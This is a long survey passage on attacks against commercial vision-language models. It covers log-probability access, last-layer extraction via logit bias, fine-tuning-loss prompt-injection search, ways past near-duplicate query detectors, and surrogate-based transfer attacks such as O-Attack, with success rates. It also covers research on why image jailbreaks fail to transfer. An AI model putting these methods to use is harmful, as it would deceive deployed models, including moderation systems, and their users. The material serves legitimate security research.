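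J_Kvt later asked, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether the missing log probabilities were a bug. An unnamed respondent answered that the interface was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". J_Kvt could still get log probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The exchange must date from 21 July 2026 or later, because Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash on that day.

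This remaining route is closing. On 18 September 2026, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them. *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a page on the announcement aggregator Releasebot, lists a 1 December notice about upcoming deprecations and automatic routing that affect Gemini 2.5. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October, and Google's changelog through the end of that month doesn't mention restoring log probabilities. This is weak evidence that they are still unavailable, since the changelog doesn't mention their removal from Gemini 3 either.

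Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a service that lets developers send requests written for OpenAI's interface to Claude. The service ignores any request for log probabilities and always leaves that part of the reply empty. The page covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, so it dates from November 2026 or later. It recommends Anthropic's own interface for several features that the service lacks, but log probabilities are not among them.

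| Models | Log probabilities in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | With reasoning off; developers report faults with more than one alternative |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently with reasoning off |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On Vertex AI in summer 2026; Google has since restricted access to the 2.5 models |
| Gemini 3 models | None, according to a forum reply |
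| Claude | None through the compatibility service |

Owners of closed models can withhold output probabilities, and mostly do so for their most capable models. An attacker who needs probabilities can still try cheaper or older models. Zer0-Jack, for example, attacked GPT-4o using log probabilities. OpenAI's reference page lists that model without a shutdown date, although some older versions of it have one.

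### How partial access has leaked more than intended

Researchers have twice recovered much more information from the limited numerical outputs that model owners returned. In the first case, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that customers could use log probabilities to extract the last layer of some of OpenAI's models.

The method combined log probabilities with logit bias, a setting that adds a number to a chosen token's score before the model selects its next token. The interface returned log probabilities for only a few likely tokens, but a customer could raise an unlikely token's score until it appeared in the list. The difference between two tokens' log probabilities equals the difference between their scores, so the customer could subtract the known bias to recover the original gap. Repeating this for every token recovered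 the full set of scores.

The last layer of a language model multiplies an internal vector by a matrix to produce a score for each token. The vector might have 2,000 entries and the vocabulary 100,000 tokens. The scores can then vary in only about 2,000 independent directions, however many sets of them a customer collects. Counting these directions reveals the length of the internal vector, and the directions reveal the matrix, up to a change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues extracted this layer from two small OpenAI models for under $20. They also found the vector length of GPT-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000.

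A white-box attack on images requires gradients through the whole language model and the vision encoder, so the last layer alone is not enough. Recovering full scores matters more to a query-based attacker, because it lets them measure the score of any next token. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. Carlini and colleagues had recommended, among other measures, that model owners prevent customers from using logit bias and log probabilities in the same request. Anthropic's compatibility service ignores both settings.

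In the second case, *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used the training loss that Google's fine-tuning service reported to customers. This loss measures how unlikely the answer in a training example is under the model, so it is close to the negative log probability of a whole text that the customer chose. Chat interfaces almost never provide that number.

Fine-tuning normally changes the model, which would make the loss a poor guide to the original. Labunets and colleagues therefore chose settings that changed the model as little as possible. They then submitted candidate prompts as training examples, kept those with the lowest loss and searched for better ones. The resulting prompts, meant to make a model follow instructions hidden in its input, succeeded 65 to 82 per cent of the time against Gemini models.

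These attacks used text, and it is unclear how well the method would work with pixels. A service that fine-tunes on images and reports a precise loss for each one would seem to give an attacker what a score-based pixel attack needs. But such an attack takes tens of thousands of evaluations, and a fine-tuning job is much slower than a chat request. Labunets and colleagues describe a trade-off between security and usefulness, because honest developers use the same losses to check whether their training is working. The service's owner could report the losses less precisely or restrict the training settings, but either would make the service somewhat less useful.

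### Can a text score replace the probabilities?

Repeat-After-Me shows that attackers don't need output probabilities for visible text, because they can score the text of a reply by how close it comes to their goal. HardPatch also scores replies this way.

When an attacker changes an image's pixels, the score of a single reply stays the same until the wording changes. The average score over many replies changes smoothly, however, because the image affects the probability of every possible reply. The attacker can therefore use text scores to estimate how small pixel changes affect the average. As with estimating probabilities by counting answers, this requires sampling many replies, although a graded score can reduce the number needed.

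If individual scores have standard deviation σ, detecting a change of Δ in their average at two standard errors takes 8σ²/Δ² replies for each image. A yes-or-no score with even odds has σ = 0.5, so detecting a change of 0.001 takes two million replies per image. If a similarity score has σ = 0.1, the same change takes 80,000. If the model returned probabilities, two requests in total would be enough.

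The attacker can also make larger changes. Covering part of a picture or replacing a sentence may alter the average score by 0.1, and with σ = 0.1 the attacker would need only eight replies per version to detect the difference. Withholding probabilities is therefore a weak defence against attacks whose individual changes have large effects, but a much stronger one against attacks that combine thousands of tiny pixel changes, each of which barely affects the reply.

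### Price, randomness and detection

Prices vary with the model and the size of the image. For a rough comparison, suppose 1,000 image queries cost $2. A strong model may cost several times as much, which would raise every total proportionally.

| Task | Image queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat-After-Me, median successful tool call on Claude Opus 4.7 | 544 | $1.09 |
| 50,000 queries that return the probability needed | 50,000 | $100 |
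| One reliable comparison from text alone, for a change of 0.001 | 4 million | $8,000 |
| 25,000 reliable comparisons | 100 billion | $200 million |
| 150,000 noisier comparisons, with 20,000 replies per image | 6 billion | $12 million |

The second row uses ZO-SPSA's stated query budget, and the last two rows show what a similar search might cost without probabilities. Even the lower of those two costs is far too high for one adversarial image.

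A customer may be able to reduce the $12 million cost by requesting many replies at once, since OpenAI allows up to 128 replies per request on some models. If OpenAI charges for the image only once per request, the cost falls to about $94,000, plus the price of six billion short replies. That would still be too expensive for most purposes. Anthropic's compatibility service allows only one reply per request, so this method does not work there.

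Rate limits also affect how long querying takes. At 1,000 requests a minute, six billion queries would take more than 11 years if sent separately, or about a month in batches of 128. Owners can set a lower limit for log probabilities than for ordinary requests. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread from the Gemini 1.5 period, one developer reported reaching a daily cap on log probability requests after three calls.

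An attacker needs many more queries because the model uses different random numbers for each reply. If the attacker could make the model use the same random numbers for both images in a pair, the two answers would differ in only about one pair in a thousand, because of the 0.001 change in probability. The attacker could then detect the change with about 4,000 pairs, instead of two million replies for each image. A seed, which is a number that fixes the random choices, would make this possible if it worked perfectly.

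OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't guarantee the same response to the same request. OpenAI has deprecated its seed setting, Google promises only a best effort to repeat a response, and Anthropic's compatibility service ignores the seed. Attackers also have less control over temperature, which controls randomness. Google ignores custom temperatures on Gemini 3.6 Flash, and Anthropic rejects values below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models. An attacker therefore cannot make these models always choose the most likely token, and may mistake random variation for the effect of a perturbation.

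These queries could also reveal the attack. Sampling requires sending one image thousands of times, and gradient estimation requires sending thousands of versions that differ by a few pixel values. The model's owner could store a compact fingerprint of each image and flag any account that keeps submitting close matches. Honest customers also send similar images, such as successive frames from a fixed camera, so the owner would have to tolerate some repetition or accept false alarms.

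Such checks are also easier to evade than they might appear. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) studied defences of this kind for image classifiers. They adapted existing query attacks to learn how similar two images had to be to trigger the defence, and then to send only images that differed more. This raised the attacks' success rate from almost zero to almost 100 per cent in several tests. But larger differences between images make a gradient estimate less accurate, and an attacker who sees only text has to send each image many times, which makes the pattern much harder to hide.

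## Transfer-based attacks: building on a surrogate and applying to the target

A transfer-based attacker builds the image on surrogates without querying the target. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, don't count the request that delivers the image as a query. Withholding probabilities, limiting requests and checking for near-identical images do nothing against this attacker, because the target's owner sees a single request containing what looks like an ordinary photograph.

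### The feature-matching objective

The attacker starts with two pictures. The source image, x_s, is the one people will see, and the target image, x_t, shows the scene that the attacker wants the model to describe. The aim is to alter the source image until surrogate encoders produce nearly the same vectors for it as for the target image. For M surrogate encoders E₁ to E_M, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, write the objective in this form:

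choose δ to maximise (1/M) · Σ cos(E_i(x_s + δ), E_i(x_t)), with no pixel value changing by more than ε

The attacker computes the same feature loss as in the white-box attacks, but on a surrogate encoder. They then run PGD or a similar method, typically for 300 steps with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

The attack works only if the target model's own encoder also represents the altered image much like the target image. High similarity on the surrogates doesn't guarantee this. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several versions of one attack in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. The version that brought the two images closest together on the surrogates had the lowest success rate on commercial models, apparently because it relied on changes that affect the surrogates but not other encoders. Most later improvements are meant to rule out such changes.

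### Reducing the dependence on one surrogate

At each step, M-Attack, introduced by Li and colleagues, takes a random crop covering 50 to 100 per cent of the altered image, enlarges it to full size and matches it to the target image. A pattern that works only on the whole image will fail on most crops, so the attack has to build recognisable pieces of the target scene into many overlapping regions. Cropping the source image was essential, while cropping the target image as well made little difference. Rotating or shifting the source also worked fairly well, but changing its colours instead of cropping it did much worse.

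Adding colour changes can still help. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* describes IAU-FOA, an attack that optimises over copies of the image at five brightness levels, from a quarter to four times the original brightness, each with a random colour balance. Without these copies, its average success on six commercial models fell from 85.5 to 67.5 per cent.

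Averaging over several surrogate encoders favours changes that affect all of them, because a change that exploits a quirk of one encoder has little effect on the others. M-Attack uses three versions of CLIP, which divide the image into patches 14, 16 and 32 pixels wide. The encoders with small patches contribute fine detail to the perturbation, and the one with large patches adds overall structure. Using one encoder instead of three cut success by about 40 per cent.

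Three versions of CLIP may share quirks, since they all learned by matching pictures to captions. MPCAttack (2026) adds DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, and the encoder of a small open VLM, InternVL3-1B. IAU-FOA uses the same five surrogates and gives more weight at each step to those whose similarity score has just risen. Its average was 85.5 per cent, compared with 80.0 with equal weights and 81.7 with random weights, so a little of the gain may come from varying the weights at all.

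**Local features.** CLIP produces one summary vector for the whole image and one vector for each patch. M-Attack matches only the summary vector, but a VLM such as LLaVA passes the patch vectors to its language model. These could still encode the original scene after the attack changes the summary vector.

FOA-Attack (2025), the predecessor of IAU-FOA, therefore matches patch vectors too. It sorts them into clusters, so that a stretch of grass or a dog's coat might form one cluster, then pairs the clusters of the altered image with those of the target image. The cost of pairing two clusters is 1 minus their cosine. Suppose the altered image has clusters A and B, the target image has C and D, and the cosines are as follows:

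| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Pairing A with C and B with D gives a total of 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, and the alternative gives 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. The attack chooses the pairing with the lower total and alters the pixels to reduce that total further. With more clusters, it finds the pairing by optimal transport, which can also split one cluster among several partners.

FOA-Attack requires every cluster to be fully matched, even one that represents a patch of sky when the target image shows a kitchen. IAU-FOA relaxes this requirement for clusters with no good match, which raised its average from 81.2 to 85.5 per cent. Removing local matching altogether lowered it to 69.2 per cent.

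The attacks described so far match only the output of the image encoder's last layer. CLIP's training compares images with captions only there, so that layer may be the most specialised to that particular encoder. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matches a block of late layers instead. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) presents PRAF-Attack, which also matches intermediate layers. It selects them separately for each pair of images and ignores the patches that match worst.

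### From Bard to MPCAttack

The earliest well-known result against a commercial VLM is a 2023 study of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Its attack, SSA-CWA, used several surrogates and searched for perturbations that keep working under slight changes, on the theory that these would also transfer to a new model. Li and colleagues cite a success rate of 22 per cent, where any wrong description counted as a success, and Bard rejected another 5 per cent of the images. When Li and colleagues used SSA-CWA to try to make models describe one chosen scene, it succeeded 9 per cent of the time on GPT-4o, 5 per cent on Claude 3.5 and 4 per cent on Gemini 2.0.

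Li and colleagues also examined how such attacks failed. The perturbations looked like nearly uniform noise, and models often responded with vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Such responses made up 45 to 76 per cent of the failures on Gemini 2.0, depending on the attack. The models evidently detected something wrong with the image but did not identify another scene in it.

In 2025, M-Attack succeeded on 95 per cent of 100 images against GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 78 per cent against Gemini 2.0 and 29 per cent against Claude 3.5. These rates use a looser threshold for success than later papers do. For a stricter measure, Li and colleagues labelled each target image with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and checked which ones appeared in the model's description. GPT-4o's description contained at least one keyword for 82 per cent of the images, but every keyword for only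 13 per cent.

M-Attack-V2 (2026) uses ten crops at every step instead of one, which makes the gradient steadier, and adds extra target images that resemble the main one. VCP-Attack (2026) is a contrastive method that looks for directions in the encoder's vector space that separate the target scene from others, and moves the image along them. Nie and colleagues ran their own O-Attack and the other methods on ten recent models, but they describe VCP-Attack without testing it.

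| Attack | Main addition | Surrogates | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | Random crops | Three CLIP encoders | 36.2% |
| FOA-Attack | Local features | The same three | 44.0% |
| MPCAttack | Encoders trained in different ways | The same three, DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B | 64.6% |
| M-Attack-V2 | Many crops per step, extra target images | Four CLIP encoders | 65.5% |
| O-Attack | Late layers, captions, random dropout | The same three as M-Attack | 77.1% |

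The attacks in the table use different surrogates, so it doesn't fully separate the effect of a method from the effect of its encoders. The IAU-FOA tests separate the two by using the same five surrogates for all the methods compared. On six commercial models, M-Attack averaged 34.8 per cent, FOA-Attack 39.7, M-Attack-V2 53.7, MPCAttack 58.9 and IAU-FOA 75.0. Much of the progress since 2025 therefore comes from the methods themselves.

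### How O-Attack works

O-Attack, published in September 2026, is a three-stage attack. It uses no better surrogates than M-Attack did, and two of its three CLIP encoders date from 2021.

It begins by choosing layers. Nie and colleagues used a measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares how two layers arrange the same set of pictures. If both layers place dogs near other dogs and far from buses, the score is high, even when the vectors themselves have different lengths. Let X and Y hold the two layers' vectors, with one row per picture and the average subtracted:

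CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and the score runs from 0 to 1. Within each encoder, pairs of layers near the end could score above 0.9. O-Attack uses the last 15 image layers and last 5 text layers of the largest CLIP encoder, and the last 4 image layers and last 2 text layers of each of the two smaller ones.

The attack then varies the surrogates with dropout, which randomly switches off a small part of each encoder's calculations at every step. This makes each encoder behave slightly differently from step to step, so the attacker in effect has many surrogates instead of three. The maximum dropout rate rises during the attack from 10 to 15 per cent in the largest encoder and from 5 to 10 per cent in the others.

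Finally, O-Attack looks for changes on which all these variants agree. It computes an image score, which is the altered image's similarity to the target image, and a caption score, which is its similarity to a caption of the target minus its similarity to a caption of the source. Each step uses ten differently cropped views. With μ for the mean of a score across encoders and views, σ² for its variance, and the subscripts v and t for image and caption scores, the loss is:

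L = −μ_v + λ_v σ_v² + α(−μ_t + λ_t σ_t²)

The constants λ and α set the weight of each term. Suppose one perturbation scores 0.6 on all three encoders, while another scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Their means are equal, but the variance terms favour the first because its scores are consistent. The target model is a fourth encoder that the attacker can't see, and a perturbation that fails on one of the three known encoders seems more likely to fail on the target too.

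Nie and colleagues removed parts of the attack and measured its success on six models. Without dropout, adding the extra image layers raised the average success rate from 60.7 to 71.2 per cent. Adding dropout raised it to 81.4, and removing the captions from the full attack lowered it to 64.2. These smaller tests probably used about 100 image pairs per model, since most of the results for individual models are whole percentages. Differences of a few points may be noise, but these are larger.

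### O-Attack's results on commercial models

The main test used 1,000 image pairs, with source images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and target images from COCO. Each model described both the altered source image and the target image. Another language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.5 counted as a success.

| Model | M-Attack | Best earlier attack | O-Attack |
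|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 29.1% | 46.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8% | 76.7% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 77.6% | 80.9% |
| Average of ten commercial models | 36.2% | 65.5% | 77.1% |
| Seed 2.0 | 12.6% | 23.4% | 49.2% |

Seed 2.0, from ByteDance, belongs to a second group of 14 widely used models, on which O-Attack averaged 81.7 per cent. Seed 2.0 was the hardest of all 24 models for O-Attack, and earlier attacks had barely worked on it. O-Attack's advantage over the best earlier attack varies widely: it was only 3 to 5 points on Claude and Gemini, but more than 30 on GPT 5.4.

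The table shortens the names of the models Nie and colleagues tested. "Claude 4.6" is Claude Sonnet 4.6, "Gemini 3.1" is a preview of Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models, and "Seed 2.0" is the Lite version. The ten "commercial" models also include several whose weights are public, such as Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5. Including them doesn't inflate O-Attack's average success rate, since the attack succeeded about 81 per cent of the time on the four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

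These results undermine the premise that a closed model is safe because outsiders can't count on finding a good surrogate. Three public encoders are evidently good enough for this goal. They may be good enough because the closed models' encoders resemble them, but an attacker can benefit from that resemblance without knowing how close it is.

There is less direct evidence of similarity. Nie and colleagues measured CKA between two of their surrogates and two open models, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5, using 1,000 images and the last five layers of each encoder. The most similar pairs of layers were not always the last ones, which supports the decision to match earlier layers as well. Nobody outside the companies can make this measurement on GPT or Claude. LLaVA is also an easy case, because its encoder is a CLIP model. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that a high CKA score would not by itself show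 that an attack transfers.

Average success on six commercial models rose from 47.7 per cent at a perturbation budget of 8/255 to 67.3 per cent at 12/255 and 81.4 per cent at 16/255. White-box attacks on LLaVA exceeded 90 per cent at 8/255, so transfer attacks need considerably larger changes. At 8/255, Kimi K2.5 described the wrong scene only 25 per cent of the time. M-Attack averaged 12.2 per cent at the same budget.

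With a single CLIP encoder as the surrogate, O-Attack averaged 60.0 per cent on the same six models, and with three it averaged 81.4 per cent. A fourth encoder added less than one point. Even with one encoder, O-Attack did better than FOA-Attack with three, which averaged 46.2 per cent.

Generating one adversarial image takes about four minutes on a consumer graphics card and uses perhaps a cent's worth of electricity. Using three views per step instead of ten cuts the time to about a minute and a half but lowers average success to 71.7 per cent.

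Longer reasoning did not reliably protect the models. Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, and the attack success rate did not fall consistently on either model. On GPT-5.5 it was 64 per cent without reasoning and 70 per cent with high effort, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025, when M-Attack succeeded 94 per cent of the time on o1, an early reasoning model, and 95 per cent on GPT-4o. They suggest that the models reason only in text, after the encoder has misrepresented the image, so further reasoning starts from the wrong scene.

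### What a successful attack achieves

A successful attack makes the model describe a scene that is not there. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, an altered photograph of an ostrich still looks like an ostrich to a person, but every model shown describes people riding an elephant, and most add a river or a jungle. The attacker made the image once, without knowing which models would receive it.

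The false scene also affects performance on other tasks. When Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about the source pictures, average accuracy fell from 60.7 per cent on clean images to 16.1 per cent on altered ones. They also found that the attack can make models used for content moderation classify unsafe images as safe.

However, the attacker can choose the scene but not the wording, whereas a white-box attacker can make LLaVA produce one exact sentence. Under the rating instructions, a score just above 0.5 means that two descriptions share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details. Traces of the original image also often remain in the descriptions. When Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a motorboat so that models would describe it as sheep in a field, several models put the sheep inside a vehicle, and some mentioned the Yamaha name on the boat.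 A few described the false scene while also calling the image surreal or digitally manipulated.

Nor does feature matching make the model comply with a harmful request, and jailbreak images built on surrogates have transferred much less well.

Ordinary image processing weakens these attacks but does not stop them. In tests of IAU-FOA on six commercial models, JPEG compression lowered the average success rate from 85.5 to 80.3 per cent. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered it to 60.5 per cent, and DISCO, a learned method for cleaning images, lowered it to 58.7 per cent. A company that routinely resizes or compresses uploads is therefore probably not protected.

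### Results on newer models

Several groups have tested transfer attacks on models released since GPT 5.4, though none of the tests below included O-Attack. In August 2026, IAU-FOA's developers tested it on five recently released models, and its success rate averaged 66.7 per cent. They used the same 1,000 image pairs as in their earlier tests, so a model can be compared with its predecessor.

| Model | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
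|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The newer GPT and Claude models were somewhat harder to fool than the older ones, but the newer Gemini model was slightly easier. Updating a model evidently doesn't remove the weakness, even when nobody has adapted the attack to the new version.

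The August test is also fairer because it ran IAU-FOA on the five newer models with settings that were already fixed. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* reports choosing several of these settings, such as the number of clusters, by comparing results on the six older commercial models. Li and colleagues likewise used a smaller step size for Claude 3.5 than for other models. Neither group used a target's replies to adjust an individual image, but an attacker with no access at all would have had to guess these settings.

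Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack, VISTA, has a version that never queries the target. It covers parts of the source image, records how an open model, Qwen3-VL, changes its descriptions, and concentrates the perturbation on the regions that affect those descriptions most. On 100 image pairs, with the looser threshold, this version succeeded 93 per cent of the time on GPT-5, 81 per cent on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. M-Attack did just as well on GPT-5 and Gemini in the same test, so VISTA's advantage appeared only on Claude, where M-Attack succeeded 9 per cent of the time. However, Nie and colleagues got 42.8 per cent with M-Attack on the same Claude model.

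The newest models with published results are GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, which Shahgir and colleagues tested in November 2026 with a method called SPARK. Most attacks start each image from random noise, without using anything learned from earlier images. SPARK is a small neural network, trained on 50,400 pairs of images, that takes a source and a target image and produces a promising perturbation in four quick passes, which an existing attack then refines. On six open models, PRAF-Attack reached 63.4 per cent in 50 steps from SPARK's starting point, slightly more than it achieved in 300 steps from random noise.

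For the commercial models, Shahgir and colleagues combined SPARK with the strongest version of PRAF-Attack, which uses five surrogate encoders. They took the images from ImageNet, a standard set of photographs sorted by category, and from ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Images | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, categories used to train SPARK | 36.8% | 72.1% | 50.7% |
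| ImageNet, other categories | 37.6% | 70.0% | 47.0% |
| ObjectNet | 17.3% | 49.6% | 36.1% |

Adding SPARK to PRAF-Attack raised its success rate by 1 to 8 points, so most of the success comes from PRAF-Attack itself. Together, they averaged 76.2 per cent on the six open models for the first set of images.

Claude Opus 5.5 is nearly as easy to fool as the open models, while GPT-6.1 Sol resists most attempts. In 2025 the order was reversed, with attacks succeeding 95 per cent of the time against GPT-4o and 29 per cent against Claude 3.5. The attacks, pictures and scoring all changed between the two tests, and OpenAI has not published the design of its encoder, so the results don't show whether its image processing has become more robust. The choice of pictures also has a large effect, since the same attack on the same GPT model worked less than half as often on ObjectNet.

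## Why attacks built on surrogates fail

Images built on public encoders can make most commercial models describe a scene that isn't there. Attackers have had much less success with images meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. The main evidence is *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), in which Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tried to build jailbreak images that transfer and mostly failed.

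### Jailbreak images on more than 40 open models

Schaeffer and colleagues attacked and tested more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 that they built. Most belong to Prismatic, a family that combines various vision encoders and language models, trained with a common recipe. This let them compare models that shared an encoder, a language model, both or neither.

Each attack optimised a single image for 50,000 steps to lower the text loss, summed over every attacked model and a set of harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complies. Each pixel could take any value. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, then scored the attacked models' answers by how much they would help someone carry out the harmful request, so nonsense and mere rudeness scored low.

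The attack worked on all 30 models that were attacked individually, in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had been through safety training. But the resulting images had almost no effect on any other model. Sharing an encoder or a language model with the attacked model made no difference, and neither did the set of requests used in the attack or whether the image started as noise or as a photograph.

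Attacks such as M-Attack work better with several surrogates, so Schaeffer and colleagues also optimized images against three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, in about as many steps as it takes to jailbreak a single model, but failed on every model outside the group.

They suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. The huge search space that makes images easier to optimise than text also lets the optimiser find an image that works on eight models at once but not on a ninth. If this is right, restricting the image should help more than adding surrogates. Schaeffer and colleagues lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they do not claim that transferable jailbreak images are impossible.

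### Exceptions among near-identical models

Jailbreak images did transfer between models that were almost copies of each other. In one experiment, four VLMs started from the same encoder, language model and random projector weights. The first was trained on a single dataset, and the other three on that dataset plus one or two more. An image built on the first model raised the others' scores for harmful compliance from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent on the first model.

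Images also transferred partially between successive versions of one model, but the effect faded with further training. Schaeffer and colleagues built an image on a VLM that had been through its training data once. After three passes through the data, the model scored about 40 per cent under attack, not far above its 30 per cent without an attack. Images built on a stolen early version of a closed model might therefore stop working after enough further training.

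Some developers train a VLM's projector alone before training it together with the language model, while others train both together from the start. The most informative failure involved two models that began with identical parts and differed only in this choice. An adversarial image built on the one-stage model had no effect on the two-stage model. The extra stage leaves the language model unchanged, so it only changes the projector with which the main training starts. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way image vectors enter the language model is critical to transfer.

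The last experiment used nine of these closely related models, with one as the target and images built on one, two or eight of the others. Transfer improved with each increase in the number of surrogates, and with eight the target's score came close to the maximum. The attack again failed completely on the two-stage model.

Good surrogates for jailbreak images can therefore exist, but they have to be very similar to the target. An attacker might find enough of them if the target is a product fine-tuned from a popular open model, but an outsider has no obvious way to get any if the target's owner has never released a version of it.

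### Shared inputs and private representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues later proposed an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025). They argue that an attack can transfer when it alters data that all models receive in the same form. Attacks that alter a model's internal representation usually can't, because each model represents the same information in its own way.

They prove this for a simple case. Suppose a network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a vector of H numbers that represents the input and w converts this vector into an output. A second network holds the same information in different coordinates, related to the first by an invertible matrix Q:

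- φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x)
- w̃ = Qᵀw

The second network's output is w̃ · φ̃(x) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x), so the two networks agree on every input, including an attacked input x + δ. Any attack on the input therefore transfers perfectly.

Suppose the attacker adds δ to the representation instead. The first network's output changes by w · δ, but adding the same δ to the second network's representation changes its output by w̃ · δ = w · (Qδ). For most matrices Q, these two changes are different.

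In an invented example, two networks each represent an input x with two numbers. The first has φ(x) = (3, 1) and w = (2, 0), so its output is 6. The second has both vectors rotated by 90 degrees, giving φ̃(x) = (1, −3) and w̃ = (0, −2), and its output is also 6. Adding (1, 0) to each representation raises the first network's output to 8 but leaves the second's at 6.

To estimate how much of an attack survives on average, Gupta and colleagues let Q be a random rotation or reflection and limit the length of δ. The best attack on the first network then points along w. Its transfer ratio R, the change in the second network's output divided by the change in the first's, is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw:

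R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖²

R is as likely to be negative as positive, so half the time the attack pushes the second network in the wrong direction. Its average absolute size is:

E|R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often use vectors of H = 4,096 numbers. In that case, √(2/(πH)) is about 0.012, so on average only about 1.2 per cent of the effect carries over. Much larger ratios are extremely rare, because the chance that |R| reaches t is at most 2exp(−(H − 1)t²/2), which is less than three in a billion for t = 0.1. For the same reason, a single random direction is a poor estimate of the gradient in query-based attacks.

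Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. A more basic problem arises when the proof is applied to jailbreak images. The attacker changes pixels, which every VLM receives in the same form, so the proof would count a jailbreak image as an attack on the shared input. It should then transfer perfectly between any two VLMs that compute the same function. Gupta and colleagues address this by treating text as the language model's data and an image as more like a disturbance to its internal activity, which they compare to a brain implant. This view is reasonable, but it is an analogy and needs experimental support.

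### Testing the explanation

In experiments on simpler models, Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Image perturbations made to attack one classifier fooled the others about as well, or slightly less well. Perturbations to the internal layers transferred much less, with some exceptions at the first layer.

In tests on language models, researchers optimised 80 vectors that enter the model directly in place of words. These vectors rarely worked on independently developed models, although they were also unreliable on the models they were built for. They often transferred without losing effectiveness between 13 differently fine-tuned versions of a single Llama model.

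The difference shows up in the models' representations. The average cosine between two models' vectors for the same text was above 0.9 for any two of the 13 versions and below 0.05 for independent models. The CKA measure that Nie and colleagues applied to encoders can miss this difference because it ignores rotations. The two networks in the proof would score 1 whenever Q is a rotation, and some pairs of independent language models scored as high as 0.99. So two models can organise information in nearly the same way and still be poor surrogates for an attack that depends on exact coordinates.

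Gupta and colleagues then ran two tests on VLMs. In the first, they optimised a short piece of text on two Prismatic models and tried it on 14 others, with no image. Success ranged from 0 to 100 per cent and tended to be higher when the models shared a language model. Models from the family that had resisted each other's jailbreak images were therefore often vulnerable to each other's jailbreak text.

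The second test skipped the encoder and projector, and optimised the vectors that go into the language model. These attacks transferred to other VLMs. Gupta and colleagues also compared how the models represented ordinary pictures. No two models had similar vectors just after the projector, but those with the same language model had similar vectors again by its last layer. The models therefore seem to diverge at the projector, which is consistent with the failure on the two-stage model. An outsider can't use these vector attacks directly, because a commercial interface accepts only pictures.

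Feature-matching attacks are harder to explain this way. O-Attack's images succeeded 77 per cent of the time on ten commercial models, even though each model processed them through its own encoder and whatever connects that encoder to the language model. If private coordinates were enough to stop an image attack, these images would have failed too.

### Changing what a model sees and changing what it does

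The two sets of results are compatible if an attack's success depends on the attacker's goal. The explanation below is inferred from separate experiments, and nobody appears to have tested it directly.

All VLMs learn to describe pictures in roughly the way people do. Two models may represent an elephant with completely different vectors, but each has learned to turn its own elephant vectors into the word "elephant". An image that most encoders represent as an elephant will therefore produce much the same description from both. In the terms of the proof, this attack acts on the part of the function that the two models share.

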